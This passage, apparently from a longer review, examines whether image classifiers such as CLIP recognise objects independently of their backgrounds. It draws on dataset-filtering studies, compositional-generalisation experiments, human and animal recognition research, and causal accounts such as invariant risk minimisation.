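A very large and varied training set might make such repairs unnecessary, since nobody would have to identify the shortcuts. CLIP's results give this idea some support. Roder and Schweighofer tested it without further training on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. On the hardest version, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 64.3% for AutoBackSwap, although it did much worse on Waterbirds. They attribute its success partly to the many pictures of dogs in its training data. Researchers have to control what is in that data to find out whether CLIP generalises or has just trained on similar pictures.

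In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed training images that were similar to those in the test sets. One of these sets, ImageNet-Sketch, contains drawings of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Models trained on ImageNet's photographs do badly on it, while CLIP does well, perhaps because its training images, collected from the web, include copies of the same drawings.

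For each test drawing, the researchers used an existing CLIP model to measure its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet's training set. They then discarded every web image that was more similar to the drawing than that ImageNet image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A new CLIP model trained on the rest recognised 44.8% of the drawings, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full collection. Based on the usual relation between scores on photographs and drawings, the researchers would expect an ImageNet-trained model that did equally well on photographs to recognise about 14% of the drawings.

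Close copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the filter left many other drawings in the training set, and the researchers noted that CLIP might recognise sketches of dogs by combining what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

A second experiment removed drawings much more thoroughly. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 images from a web collection as natural photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous cases. They used most of these labels to train classifiers, which they then used to sort the rest of the collection, with settings strict enough that about 98% of the images selected as photographs really were photographs. This gave them 57 million photographs. They trained one CLIP model on these and others on equally large collections that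 included renditions, then tested all the models on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong type.

| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training set contained none. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, but these are unlikely to explain the difference, because adding only clear renditions to the photographs restored all the lost accuracy (last row). The relative drop was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that more photographs would not close the gap.

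The two papers reach different conclusions from compatible measurements, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their new classifiers to the most heavily filtered collection from 2023, they found that it still contained about 11 million renditions. CLIP can recognise a test drawing without having trained on a close copy of it, but only if it has trained on plenty of other drawings. Similarly, a model might recognise a sheep on a beach without having trained on a near-identical photograph, yet still need to have trained on other pictures of beaches. The 2023 paper credits the scale and diversity of the data with producing features that generalise, whereas the 2024 paper concludes that scale alone has not solved the problem of recognising objects in an unfamiliar style.

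Neither experiment directly tests unfamiliar scenery. The 2023 study included ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles. Filtering lowered accuracy on ObjectNet only slightly, from 44.0% to 43.7%. But the web collection was not much closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet was, so the filter removed only about 266,000 images, too few for the test to show much.

### Withholding combinations from training

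Answering the question about sketches of dogs requires training data that contains dogs and sketches but no sketches of dogs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models this way in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They varied the style of the picture, such as clip art or painting, rather than the scenery. Every model trained on photographs of all the classes, and the mixture of other images differed between models. The table gives accuracy on sketches of the withheld classes.

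| Added to the photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of some other classes in the test | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that included the withheld classes | 44.3% |

The third row is surprising because adding sketches slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the style became a shortcut. If all the sketches in training show cats and horses, the model may learn that a sketch is probably a cat or a horse, and so misclassify sketches of dogs. When the training sketches showed objects that were not possible answers in the test, the model could not use this shortcut, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. This closed about 70% of the gap between training with photographs alone and training with sketches of the withheld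 classes. CLIP can therefore recombine objects and styles to a considerable extent, but examples of the exact combination still help.

Quick doodles were an exception. One model recognised 50.7% of doodles of classes it had seen as doodles in training, but only 1.7% of doodles of classes whose doodles had been withheld. It had evidently learned to label doodles without connecting them to other pictures of the same objects. Kempf and colleagues found that the network processed doodles with a more separate set of internal units than it used for other styles.

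Research on pairs of objects has also had mixed results. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on pictures whose objects had each appeared in its training data but never all together. CLIP had to match pictures with captions, and succeeded if the right match was among its top ten. It did about as well on the new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for pictures from captions, and slightly worse when searching for captions from pictures.

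Three things weaken this evidence. A picture of a sheep, a sofa, a lamp and a cup counts as new if no training picture had all four objects, even if every pair of them appeared together. The researchers counted an object as present in a training picture only if the caption named it and a tagging program found it, so they would have missed objects that the captions left out. And CLIP may rank the right picture in the top ten by recognising only one or two of its objects.

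Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found a clearer effect with a harder test, in which CLIP had to choose among ImageNet's labels. They measured how strongly two words go together in CLIP's training captions using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [share of captions with both words / (share with the first × share with the second)]

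Suppose "sheep" and "sofa" each appear in 1% of captions. If they were independent, they would appear together in one caption in 10,000. If they appear together in only one in a million, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 0.01 and the PMI is strongly negative. Dividing by the separate frequencies keeps a pair from getting a low score just because one of its words is rare.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures of such pairs. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Among four models of different sizes, the gap shrank only from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest. The image generator might draw objects less well in unusual combinations, which would exaggerate the effect. But Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of second objects onto real ImageNet photographs, and the gap was still 10 points.

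They then fine-tuned CLIP on pasted images. The gap on new pasted images fell to 1 point, but the relation between PMI and accuracy on the generated pictures hardly changed. CLIP seems to have learned to handle one kind of unusual picture rather than to recognise objects in unusual combinations generally.

### Why variety matters more than quantity

Small artificial datasets let researchers control every combination of properties in the training images. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to name two properties of an image, such as shape and colour, while withholding most of the combinations. With ten shapes and ten colours, for example, each shape might appear in only two colours, leaving 80 of the 100 combinations for testing. More training images of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on the withheld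 ones, but a greater variety of shapes, colours and combinations did.

With enough variety, the networks developed representations in which the properties add up. If the same were true of animals and scenery, the list of numbers for a sheep on snow would be the sum of one list for "sheep" and another for "snow". The representation of a new combination would then follow from three familiar ones:

cow on snow = cow on grass + sheep on snow − sheep on grass

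The cow and the snow remain, and everything else cancels. Uselis and colleagues proved that when a representation has this structure, two combinations for each shape and each colour are enough to get all the others right. The proof does not guarantee that training will produce the structure. They also tested CLIP and other large pretrained models under favourable conditions, including choosing the best version of each by its test score. Even then, accuracy on withheld combinations was above chance but far from perfect.

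A robot-control model trained with little variety can fail on new combinations of familiar objects and places. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) trained a model with each object in three of five regions of the workspace. The model always reached the right object in those regions, but it did not do so reliably when the objects were in the other two, even though it had been trained with other objects there.

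### Fine-tuning on many kinds of shortcut

Even if CLIP cannot train on every combination, a model might learn more generally to distrust misleading cues. Yang, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (NeurIPS 2025), using vision-language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Their benchmark covers 124 kinds of spurious correlation. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and a model may answer that it is raining.

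Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a shortcut might explain, and people accepted 194 of them. For each of these, the researchers generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

None of the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above 35.0% on the 124 original questions, where guessing would give 40.7%. Much of this shortfall comes from how the questions were selected, since GPT-4o had answered all of them wrongly. On the generated pictures with the misleading feature, the best model scored 50.5%. The benchmark also covers more than the sheep-and-grass problem. In its largest category, 37% of the cases, the model focused on the most eye-catching object instead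 of the one in the question.

The fine-tuning results are more informative. The researchers split the benchmark by kind of correlation and tested the models only on kinds they had not trained on. The table shows the scores of two models.

| Fine-tuning images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen kinds | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen kinds | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
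| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary images | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Generated images with misleading features | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Both | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Training on some kinds of shortcut helped with others. Each test had only about 25 original questions, but the gains are too large to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to avoid distraction and attend more to the whole scene.

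The models may instead have learned to reject whichever answer the scene suggests. That answer was always wrong in the fine-tuning images with misleading features, so rejecting it would also work on unseen kinds of shortcut. It would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the suggested answer is usually right, and both models did lose 14 to 17 points there. Testing the fine-tuned models on pictures where the umbrella is present and it really is raining could separate the two explanations.

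Changing the instructions had a smaller effect but did less damage to scores on ordinary questions, which changed by about two points. When Yang and colleagues told the models to look for misleading features before answering, GPT-4o's score on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9% and Qwen's from 37.9% to 51.6%. The instructions did not alter the networks, so the models must already have been able to extract some of the necessary information from the pictures.

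### Testing a combination known to be absent

A stronger test of whether CLIP has learned to recognise sheep in any setting would remove every picture of one combination of animal and scenery, such as sheep on sand, from the training data. Researchers would check the pictures themselves, because captions often leave out the ground. They would keep plenty of pictures of sheep elsewhere and of other things on sand. The other things should not be mostly camels, or the model might learn to label any animal on sand as a camel, much as the sketches of some classes seem to have misled CLIP about other classes.

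The researchers would then train a second model on a collection with the same number of sheep pictures removed at random, and test both models on real photographs of sheep on sand. If the first model did as well as the second, its success could not be due to training on pictures of sheep on sand. If it did worse, the difference would show how much the missing examples mattered. The experiment should also include an animal with many lookalikes, such as the water snake, since context seems to matter most for these animals.

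## Comparisons with people and other animals

Most psychologists who have tested whether context affects how well people recognise objects, in experiments dating back to the 1970s, have found that it does, at least when people get only a glimpse. People know what sheep are, so these results count against the assumption that a viewer who has learned what a sheep is would recognise sheep equally well anywhere. Anyone who treats a network's reliance on context as a failure to learn what a sheep is makes that assumption.

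### People at a glance

In 1975, Stephen Palmer showed students a line drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, then briefly showed them a single object to name. Sometimes the object fitted the scene (a loaf of bread), sometimes it did not (a drum), and sometimes it did not fit but looked like something that would have (a mailbox shaped like a loaf). A teaching handout from ShortcutsTV (2017) gives the results for 64 students.

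In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) tested how well people recognise objects within scenes. The 96 students read an object's name, such as "fire hydrant", then saw a line drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, too short a time to move their eyes to a second point. A mask of random lines followed, to interfere with further processing of the drawing. A dot on the mask marked where an object had been, and the students said whether that object was the one named. Some objects were in their ordinary places. Others had one, two or three faults: they could be in the wrong kind of scene, in the wrong position, floating in the air, the wrong size or see-through.

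*Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) describes experiments that Davenport and Mary Potter first published in 2004. They edited objects into 28 colour photographs, so that a zebra might appear on the African plains or in a living room. Twelve people saw each photograph for 80 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and typed the object's name. Another twelve saw the objects on a plain white background.

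The table gives the share of objects that people named or detected correctly in the three studies.

| What people saw | Object fits | Object does not fit | Object with no scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scene, then a brief view of the object | 83% | 49% (40% if it resembled something that fitted) | 63% |
| A line drawing for 150 ms | 75% | 55% | not tested |
| A colour photograph for 80 ms | 82% | 68% | 91% |

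Palmer showed each object by itself, so the scene could not have hidden any part of it and could only have changed what the students expected. As in the earlier sheep calculation, the context changes the prior odds: a kitchen makes a loaf more likely, and a glimpse of a mailbox may be too weak as evidence to outweigh that.

In the line drawings, people found a hydrant on top of a mailbox in a street about as hard to detect as a hydrant in a kitchen, so their expectations were more specific than "hydrants belong in streets". A misplaced object did not make normally placed objects in the same drawing harder to detect, so it had not simply stopped people from understanding the scene.

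Davenport's participants did best with no background, whereas Palmer's did better after seeing a fitting scene than after seeing none. This is probably because a surrounding background can give information about an object but also make it harder to pick out than it would be on white, where its outline is clear. Networks may have a similar difficulty, as the Waterbirds network trained only on grey backgrounds did when scenery appeared.

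The 2004 result came from only twelve people and 28 photographs, so it needed confirming. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) reports a replication. Davenport (2007) used pictures with two objects in the foreground and found that people named objects more accurately when both came from the same setting, whether or not the objects fitted the background.

People's 14-point drop for unfitting photographs is larger than the 6 points that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost between same-class and random backgrounds in ImageNet-9. This doesn't show that the network depends less on context than people do, because it chose among nine broad classes with no time limit, while the people had to come up with "zebra" after a glimpse. But a drop of this size is clearly compatible with knowing what a zebra is.

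### Whether context changes what people see

Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson argued in 1998 that many of these effects came from guessing. They mainly criticised how Biederman and colleagues had calculated sensitivity, which compares how often people say "yes" when the named object is present with how often they do when it is absent. By that calculation, sensitivity fell from 1.62 for objects in ordinary places to 0.54 for those with three faults.

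People say "yes" more readily to the name of an object that suits the scene, which can distort measures of how well they detect it. Suppose someone sees the setting but none of the objects, and says "yes" to "sofa" 60% of the time after a living room and 20% of the time after a street. The answers don't depend on whether a sofa is there, so sensitivity is zero in both settings. But if a researcher averages the two false-alarm rates and uses the resulting 40% for both settings, the viewer seems to detect sofas in living rooms, where the hit rate is 60%, and to do worse than chance in streets, where it is 20%.

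Davenport explains that Biederman and colleagues had averaged false alarms across objects that fit the scene and objects that did not. When Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment and calculated the two rates separately, the advantage for fitting objects disappeared. They also asked people to choose between two objects that either both fit the scene or both did not, so that the scene gave no clue to the answer, and again found no effect of context. They concluded that people identify objects separately from the scene around them.

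In Davenport and Potter's experiment, people typed the object's name themselves rather than confirming one they were given. In 168 trials with unfitting backgrounds, they named the object that belonged in the scene only once, so guessing from the background can't explain the result. Davenport also points out that Hollingworth and Henderson's forced-choice experiments tested the unfitting object whenever a scene contained one, which may have helped people prepare for it. But people could still have combined a poor view of the object with an expectation from the background. Someone might type "zebra" after seeing a blur of stripes on the plains but be unsure after seeing the same blur in a living room.

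This dispute resembles the one about what networks represent. If Hollingworth and Henderson are right, people represent the object separately from the scene, and the scene affects only the answer they give, as it seemed to in the pretrained Waterbirds networks. If Davenport is right, the scene affects how people process the object itself. Under either account, what people say after a glimpse depends partly on context.

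Many of Davenport's participants left the answer blank or gave a vague one, such as "indoors" for a living room, and an answer of "animal" for a zebra counted as wrong. These errors are milder than calling a sheep in a kitchen a cat, and closer to SpeciesNet's answer of "bovidae family" for a buffalo. A standard classifier that has to pick one label from a list cannot give a blank or vague answer unless the list includes one, so some of the difference between people's errors and classifiers' errors may come from the form of the test.

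### The same pictures for people and networks

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, gave people and networks the same task. They used 2,259 photographs of everyday scenes containing objects from 55 categories, and ran ten experiments with 80 online participants each. A box first marked where the object would be, then the photograph appeared, usually for 200 milliseconds, and the participant typed one word. An answer counted as correct if it matched one given by other people who had seen the whole photograph with no time limit.

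When participants saw only a tight rectangle around the object, they named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. When they saw the whole photograph, accuracy rose to roughly 66% for the smallest objects, a 4.7-fold increase, and to roughly 74% for the largest, a 1.1-fold increase. People therefore relied on context most when the object itself gave them little information, as expected from the sheep calculation.

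Zhang and colleagues also built a network, CATNet, that processes an enlarged view of the object alongside the whole photograph and combines the two. They trained it on ordinary labelled photographs, without any of the human answers. Its results followed a similar pattern to people's, and the whole photograph multiplied its accuracy by 2.5 for the smallest objects and 1.05 for the largest. When the researchers pasted objects into photographs where they did not belong, both people and CATNet did worse than with the tight rectangle, which showed almost no context.

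In the experiment with pasted objects, people averaged 43% accuracy and CATNet 44%. The similarity doesn't mean much, because CATNet picked from 55 labels while people could type any word. The changes in accuracy across conditions are more informative, and these had a correlation of 0.93 between people and CATNet. Two existing networks, DeepLab and YOLO3, had correlations with people of 0.91 and 0.87, although YOLO3 averaged only 19% accuracy. A network's accuracy can evidently vary across conditions much as people's does, even when it is far lower overall. Zhang and colleagues write that clear gaps between models and people remain, including for large objects out of context, which is the case most like a sheep in a kitchen.

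Pasting creates odd edges and sizes, and people gained less from a pasted background of the right kind than from the original one. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) avoids cut edges by using computer-generated scenes, which let researchers separately control whether an object obeys gravity, appears with its usual neighbours and has a normal size. People again saw the images for only 200 milliseconds.

Newer work suggests that vision-language models differ in how a background affects them. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) asked two models to identify objects from eight options, first in the full scene and then with everything but the object greyed out. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 62% to 71% without the scene, while InternVL's fell from 91% to 76%.

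The choice of wrong options makes it hard to tell from these figures whether InternVL uses context to recognise objects and whether context distracts LLaVA. Each of the seven wrong options was an object typical of a different kind of scene, so a model that recognised the kitchen could often pick the kitchen object without looking at it. Both models identified at least 96% of the scenes. Some of InternVL's 15-point advantage with the full scene may therefore come from eliminating options. LLaVA could have used the same strategy but apparently made little use of it. Testing the models with several kitchen objects as options would show how much the scene helps them tell one object from another.

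People learn links between objects and settings easily. Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room*, replaced household objects in simulated rooms with made-up ones. Participants watched 40 short clips of these objects, each once, with no names or feedback. In a second set of clips, a black patch covered the object and participants had to work out which one it was. They did better than chance, and naming the objects during training improved accuracy only slightly.

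A network that Liu and colleagues designed for the task did better than the participants. Since the object was completely hidden, this shows only that the network had learned which objects go with which surroundings. Both networks and people can use context whether they know an object's shape well or not at all, so their use of it is not evidence of either knowledge or ignorance of the object.

### A glimpse and a clear view

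All these measurements of people's accuracy on visible objects come from brief views. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between 50 and 200 milliseconds, but even 200 milliseconds is shorter than the roughly 300 that our eyes usually rest on one point. None of the experiments shows that a person looking at a large, clear photograph of a zebra in a living room would fail to name it.

The human labels used to test networks are indirect evidence that people would succeed. Experts identified the coyotes at the new camera-trap locations, and people identified the polar bears on grass in CounterAnimal that CLIP missed. CounterAnimal excludes unclear photographs, so this does not show that people can name every animal everywhere. CLIP classified those photographs without a time limit or a mask, so comparing its errors with people's errors after 80 milliseconds would be misleading.

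Networks, however, may have limits similar to those of a person who only glimpses a picture. Many reduce every photograph to a small square, so a distant animal loses most of its detail. A standard classifier also processes an image once, from first layer to last, while people seem to keep processing a picture after it disappears. Zhang and colleagues found that a mask after 50 or 100 milliseconds reduced the benefit people got from the whole photograph but did not affect their accuracy with the tight rectangle. They take this as a sign that using context involves repeated processing, which the mask interrupts.

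Whether repeated processing would help networks recognise misplaced objects is less clear. CATNet updates its answer in steps, each representing 25 milliseconds of viewing, and extra steps did not change its accuracy. But this was one design from 2019, and Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of viewing time on photographs that showed the object in its original setting.

### Pigeons, monkeys and newborn chicks

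Animals cannot tell researchers what they have recognised, so researchers can only infer it from their responses, as they do with classifiers. In *Complex Visual Concept in the Pigeon*, Herrnstein and Loveland (1964) gave pigeons food for pecking at slides that had a person in them. The people varied widely in position, distance and clothing, and were often partly hidden. The pigeons learned to peck more at slides with people, including slides they had not seen before.

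The pigeons' success on new slides shows that they had not just memorised the old ones. They may still have been responding to something other than the people, because the new slides probably contained the same shortcuts, just as a classifier's ordinary test set shares shortcuts with its training set. Greene (1983), in *Feature Memorization in Pigeon Concept Formation*, found evidence that pigeons doing a similar task had partly learned incidental features of the training pictures.

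*The Person Concept in Monkeys* (D'Amato and Van Sant, 1988) gives a clearer example. The capuchins in this study also learned to pick out slides with people and succeeded on new ones. But their mistakes showed that they tended to choose slides with patches of red, including one of a watermelon and one of a hyena carrying a dead flamingo. Red may have been a useful clue to skin or clothing. As with Azure's sheep, the shortcut was visible only in the errors, because the overall score was high.

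These findings weaken the argument that relying on a shortcut shows that a system has no real grasp of objects. Capuchins constantly deal with objects and other animals, and they can surely tell a person from a watermelon. But to earn food in the experiment, they needed only some difference between the slides, and red was apparently good enough. A classifier's training likewise requires only some difference that leads to the right label. However, monkeys' behaviour outside the experiment gives us independent evidence of what they can do, whereas a classifier does nothing except label images.

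Researchers can control almost everything an animal sees if they begin at birth. Justin Wood and colleagues hatch chicks in darkness and raise them in chambers where the only object they see is a virtual one on a screen. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous moving thing they see, so they later spend more time near the object they recognise than near an unfamiliar one. This lets the researchers test recognition without training or rewarding the chicks.

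In *One-Shot Object Parsing in Newborn Chicks* (2021), Samantha and Justin Wood raised chicks with a single object on a single background. The chicks could then recognise the object on backgrounds they had never seen. Their experience would be close to the worst possible training set for a network trained on still photographs, because the object always appeared with the same background. The chicks could not have learned to ignore backgrounds by seeing the object against many of them, as a network trained with AutoBackSwap does.

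The chicks had advantages over a classifier trained on a set of photographs. The object moved while the background stayed still, which gave a strong clue to the boundary between them. The chicks also moved around and saw the screen for days, so they had a lot of visual experience, though with little variety. They may also have an evolved tendency to treat things that move together as one object. The result therefore shows that a visual system can separate an object from its background without experience of varied backgrounds, but not that it can do so by learning alone.

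In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood simulated what a chick would see as it moved around the chamber, and used those images to train vision transformers without labels. Training made the models' representations more similar for views that were close together in time. A simple classifier trained on these representations could then recognise the object from new angles, as chicks raised in the same kind of chamber could.

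This weakens the claim that transformers always need far more varied images than newborn animals. But the test concerned new viewpoints, so it doesn't show that the transformers could match the chicks on new backgrounds. The researchers also trained the simple classifier on labelled examples, which might account for some of the ability, while the chicks showed a preference with no further teaching. A closer comparison would test the transformers on an object that had always appeared with one background, without giving labelled examples on other backgrounds.

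### Whether models group objects as people do

Another approach compares how people and models organise objects they have already recognised. In the usual task, a person or model sees three objects and picks the odd one out. Given a sheep, a cow and a tractor, most people would pick the tractor. The choices made over many trials show which objects a person or model treats as similar, and roughly which properties that similarity depends on.

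Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, collected about 4.7 million judgements from models about which of three objects was the odd one out, covering 1,854 kinds of object. One model worked from text and another from pictures. The researchers then looked for a small set of dimensions on which each object could be scored to predict the choices, and found 66. Many had an obvious meaning, such as whether something is an animal or food, and the overall pattern was similar to that for people.

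This agreement is evidence that the models' knowledge of objects has some of the same structure as ours. It shows more than a list of label scores can, because picking the tractor as the odd one out requires some property that sheep and cows share. But it is little evidence that the models can recognise sheep in unusual places. A text model can group sheep with cows without being able to recognise either in a photograph, and an image model might group them because both photographs contain grass. To rule out grass as the explanation, researchers would have to show the cow in a car park and the tractor and sheep in the same field, and check whether the model still picked the tractor.

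Knowing what sheep resemble is also not enough to know what a sheep is. Someone could know that sheep are more like cows than tractors without knowing that a shorn sheep is still a sheep. Psychologists ask children what makes an animal the kind of animal it is, and such questions would test this knowledge more directly.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations Across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) explain that vision models often capture fine differences between similar things but miss the broader groups that people recognise. To bring the models' representations closer to people's, they fitted one model to human odd-one-out choices, used it to produce a much larger set of artificial choices, and trained other vision models on those. The retrained models agreed better with people and did better on several tests of generalisation, including some with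 out-of-distribution images.

This is stronger evidence that the organisation of a representation matters, because the researchers changed that organisation and accuracy improved. Accuracy may have improved because people judge a sheep on grass to be similar to a sheep in a barn, so training on their judgements reduces the influence of scenery. The judgements may instead have added information about which classes are related, without changing how much the models rely on backgrounds. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by measuring accuracy on the same objects against usual and unusual backgrounds, before and after the retraining.

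### When a failure shows that an ability is missing

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons like these, in which the test may make it harder for one side to show an ability. He recommends making the conditions as equal as possible, either by giving machines human limits or by putting people under the limits machines face. The 80-millisecond photographs are a rough example of the second approach, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

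If a system fails and we suspect that an obstacle is keeping it from showing an ability, we can remove the obstacle and see whether it succeeds. For people, this means leaving the picture on the screen. For a network, it might mean enlarging the object or replacing the scenery with grey. Grey scenery was enough to show that the Waterbirds networks could tell the birds apart.

The help given to a model must not supply the ability or give away the answer. Using the true label to choose OCCAM's mask gives away some of the answer, as does showing a model a kitchen and offering it one kitchen object and seven objects from elsewhere. Training a probe may supply the ability, as the Dominoes control showed. Successes also need to be checked for shortcuts. In Li and colleagues' test, a model that always answered as if a scene had its usual contents would have looked much better than it was if the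 questions about absent objects had been chosen at random.

If the failure remains after researchers have removed every obstacle they can think of, a missing ability becomes the more likely explanation. The camera-trap network still made extra errors at new cameras after the images were cropped, which is reasonable evidence that it had not learned enough about what some animals look like under different conditions.

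Firestone's distinction is less useful for defending a classifier when the ability being tested is context-independent recognition, because a large, clear photograph of a sheep in a kitchen is a fair test of that ability. Finding a good representation of the sheep inside the network explains the mistake and may help someone correct it, but the unchanged network still gives the wrong label. People are also less accurate when a zebra appears in a living room for 80 milliseconds, but they can look again. An ordinary classifier run again on the same image with the same weights gives the same answer.

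## What causal theory says robust recognition requires

Suppose every photograph of a sheep in a training set has grass in it, and no other photograph does. Three rules then label every training photograph correctly. A classifier could answer "sheep" whenever there is a sheep, whenever there is grass, or only when there is a sheep on grass. The training loss gives no reason to prefer any of them, since none makes a mistake. They disagree only about photographs that the training set lacks:

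| Rule | Sheep on a road | Empty pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | sheep | not sheep |
| Grass | not sheep | sheep |
| Sheep on grass | not sheep | not sheep |

One labelled photograph of a sheep on a road would rule out the second and third rules, which no number of additional photographs of sheep on grass could do. Without photographs like that, the rule a network learns depends on something other than the labels, such as its design or earlier training. Pretraining on ImageNet apparently made the difference for the Waterbirds networks that learned to tell the birds apart even though bird type and background matched perfectly in their training images. Researchers use causal theory to try to work out which assumptions or further data would settle the choice between rules.

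### Two senses of "causal"

Researchers often call the rule a classifier should learn "causal", but the word has two meanings. In the first, a cue is causal if its link to the label survives interventions on the scene. If someone carries a sheep from a pasture into a kitchen, the sheep keeps its outline but is no longer on grass. In the second, the causes are whatever makes the animal a sheep and gives it its look, such as its parents, its genes and the way it grew. The outline is not one of these causes, because shearing changes it and the animal is still a sheep.

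A cue can be causal in the first sense, in that it stays with the sheep when the scene changes, and still be a shortcut. An ear tag, for example, would still be there if the sheep were moved into a kitchen, but it isn't part of what "sheep" means. A classifier could therefore rely entirely on such cues without having learned anything about why sheep look as they do.

It is easy to confuse the two meanings. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) suggests that descriptions of an object that hold in every setting are related to the causal explanation of the object itself, the answer to "Why is it a cow?" That answer would have to mention the cow's parents, but the paper's method looks only for stable links between features and labels.

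### From the picture back to the animal

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that many classifiers predict a cause from its effect. In their example of a handwritten digit, a person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand that produces the image, so the class is the cause and the image is the effect. The same is true of a photograph of a sheep, since the sheep in front of the camera partly causes the woolly texture in the image. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) later traced this research partly to the observation that classifiers often work in this direction.

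The direction matters because Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the way a cause produces its effect does not depend on how common the cause is. Sheep look the same whether a collection contains many of them or few. But inferring the animal from the picture does depend on how common sheep are. In the earlier calculation, a sheep-like shape made a sheep 91% likely when grass carried no information and half the photographs showed sheep. If only one photograph in eleven showed a sheep, the same shape would make it 50% likely. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling how each class produces its images, then using Bayes' rule to infer the class from the image.

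They also predicted that unlabelled examples would help a system learn to infer causes from effects, but not effects from causes. Results they gathered from three other studies fitted the prediction, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar findings for language. The idea is that pictures of sheep resemble one another, so a network can group them before anyone labels them. But pictures of pastures also resemble one another, so the network could just as well group unlabelled photographs by the grass.

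Knowing the causal direction is also not enough to make a classifier ignore the grass. Schölkopf and colleagues consider one cause and one effect, with no hidden influence on both, while a photograph of a sheep also depends on the farmer, the terrain and the photographer. The grass is also partly an effect of the animal being a sheep, because farmers keep sheep where they can graze. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word "spurious" because, if the label causes a feature, the correlation between them is genuine, even if its strength varies from place to place. The grass differs from the fleece because people can remove the grass without changing the animal.

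Arjovsky and colleagues dispute the direction of causation. Their paper ends with a dialogue between two invented students, one of whom argues that in most image classification the image is the cause and the label is the effect, since a person looks at the pixels and then produces the label. The two views are compatible, because "label" can mean what the animal is or what the annotator wrote. Some iWildCam pictures still carry the label "deer" after the deer has left. Neither the student's account nor the handwriting example fits these pictures well, because their label came from other frames in the burst.

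If annotators judge every picture consistently, the link between pictures and labels is the same on beaches as in pastures, but ordinary training may still not teach a classifier that link in places where it has no examples. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a learner with limited data may prefer a simple rule that fits only the common inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues see no reason, without prior knowledge, to expect a classifier to work outside the range of its training data. So knowing the direction of cause and effect does not make it easier to tell apart the three rules at the start of this section.

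### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues look for the missing information in the source of each photograph, which developers usually discard when they shuffle photographs from different places together before training. If developers kept each source separate, as its own "environment", they could check which cues predict the label equally well in all of them.

In the paper's example, a classifier has to tell cows from camels. Green pasture appears in 80% of cow pictures from one country and 90% from another. Suppose it appears in 20% of camel pictures from the first country and 10% from the second. Pasture then favours "cow" by 4 to 1 in the first country and 9 to 1 in the second, so no single weight on pasture is best in both. If a cow-like shape favours "cow" by 10 to 1 in both countries, one weight on shape works for both.

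Invariant risk minimisation turns this into a rule for training. An encoder Φ turns pictures into features, and a classifier w computes the label from them:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on Φ in every environment e

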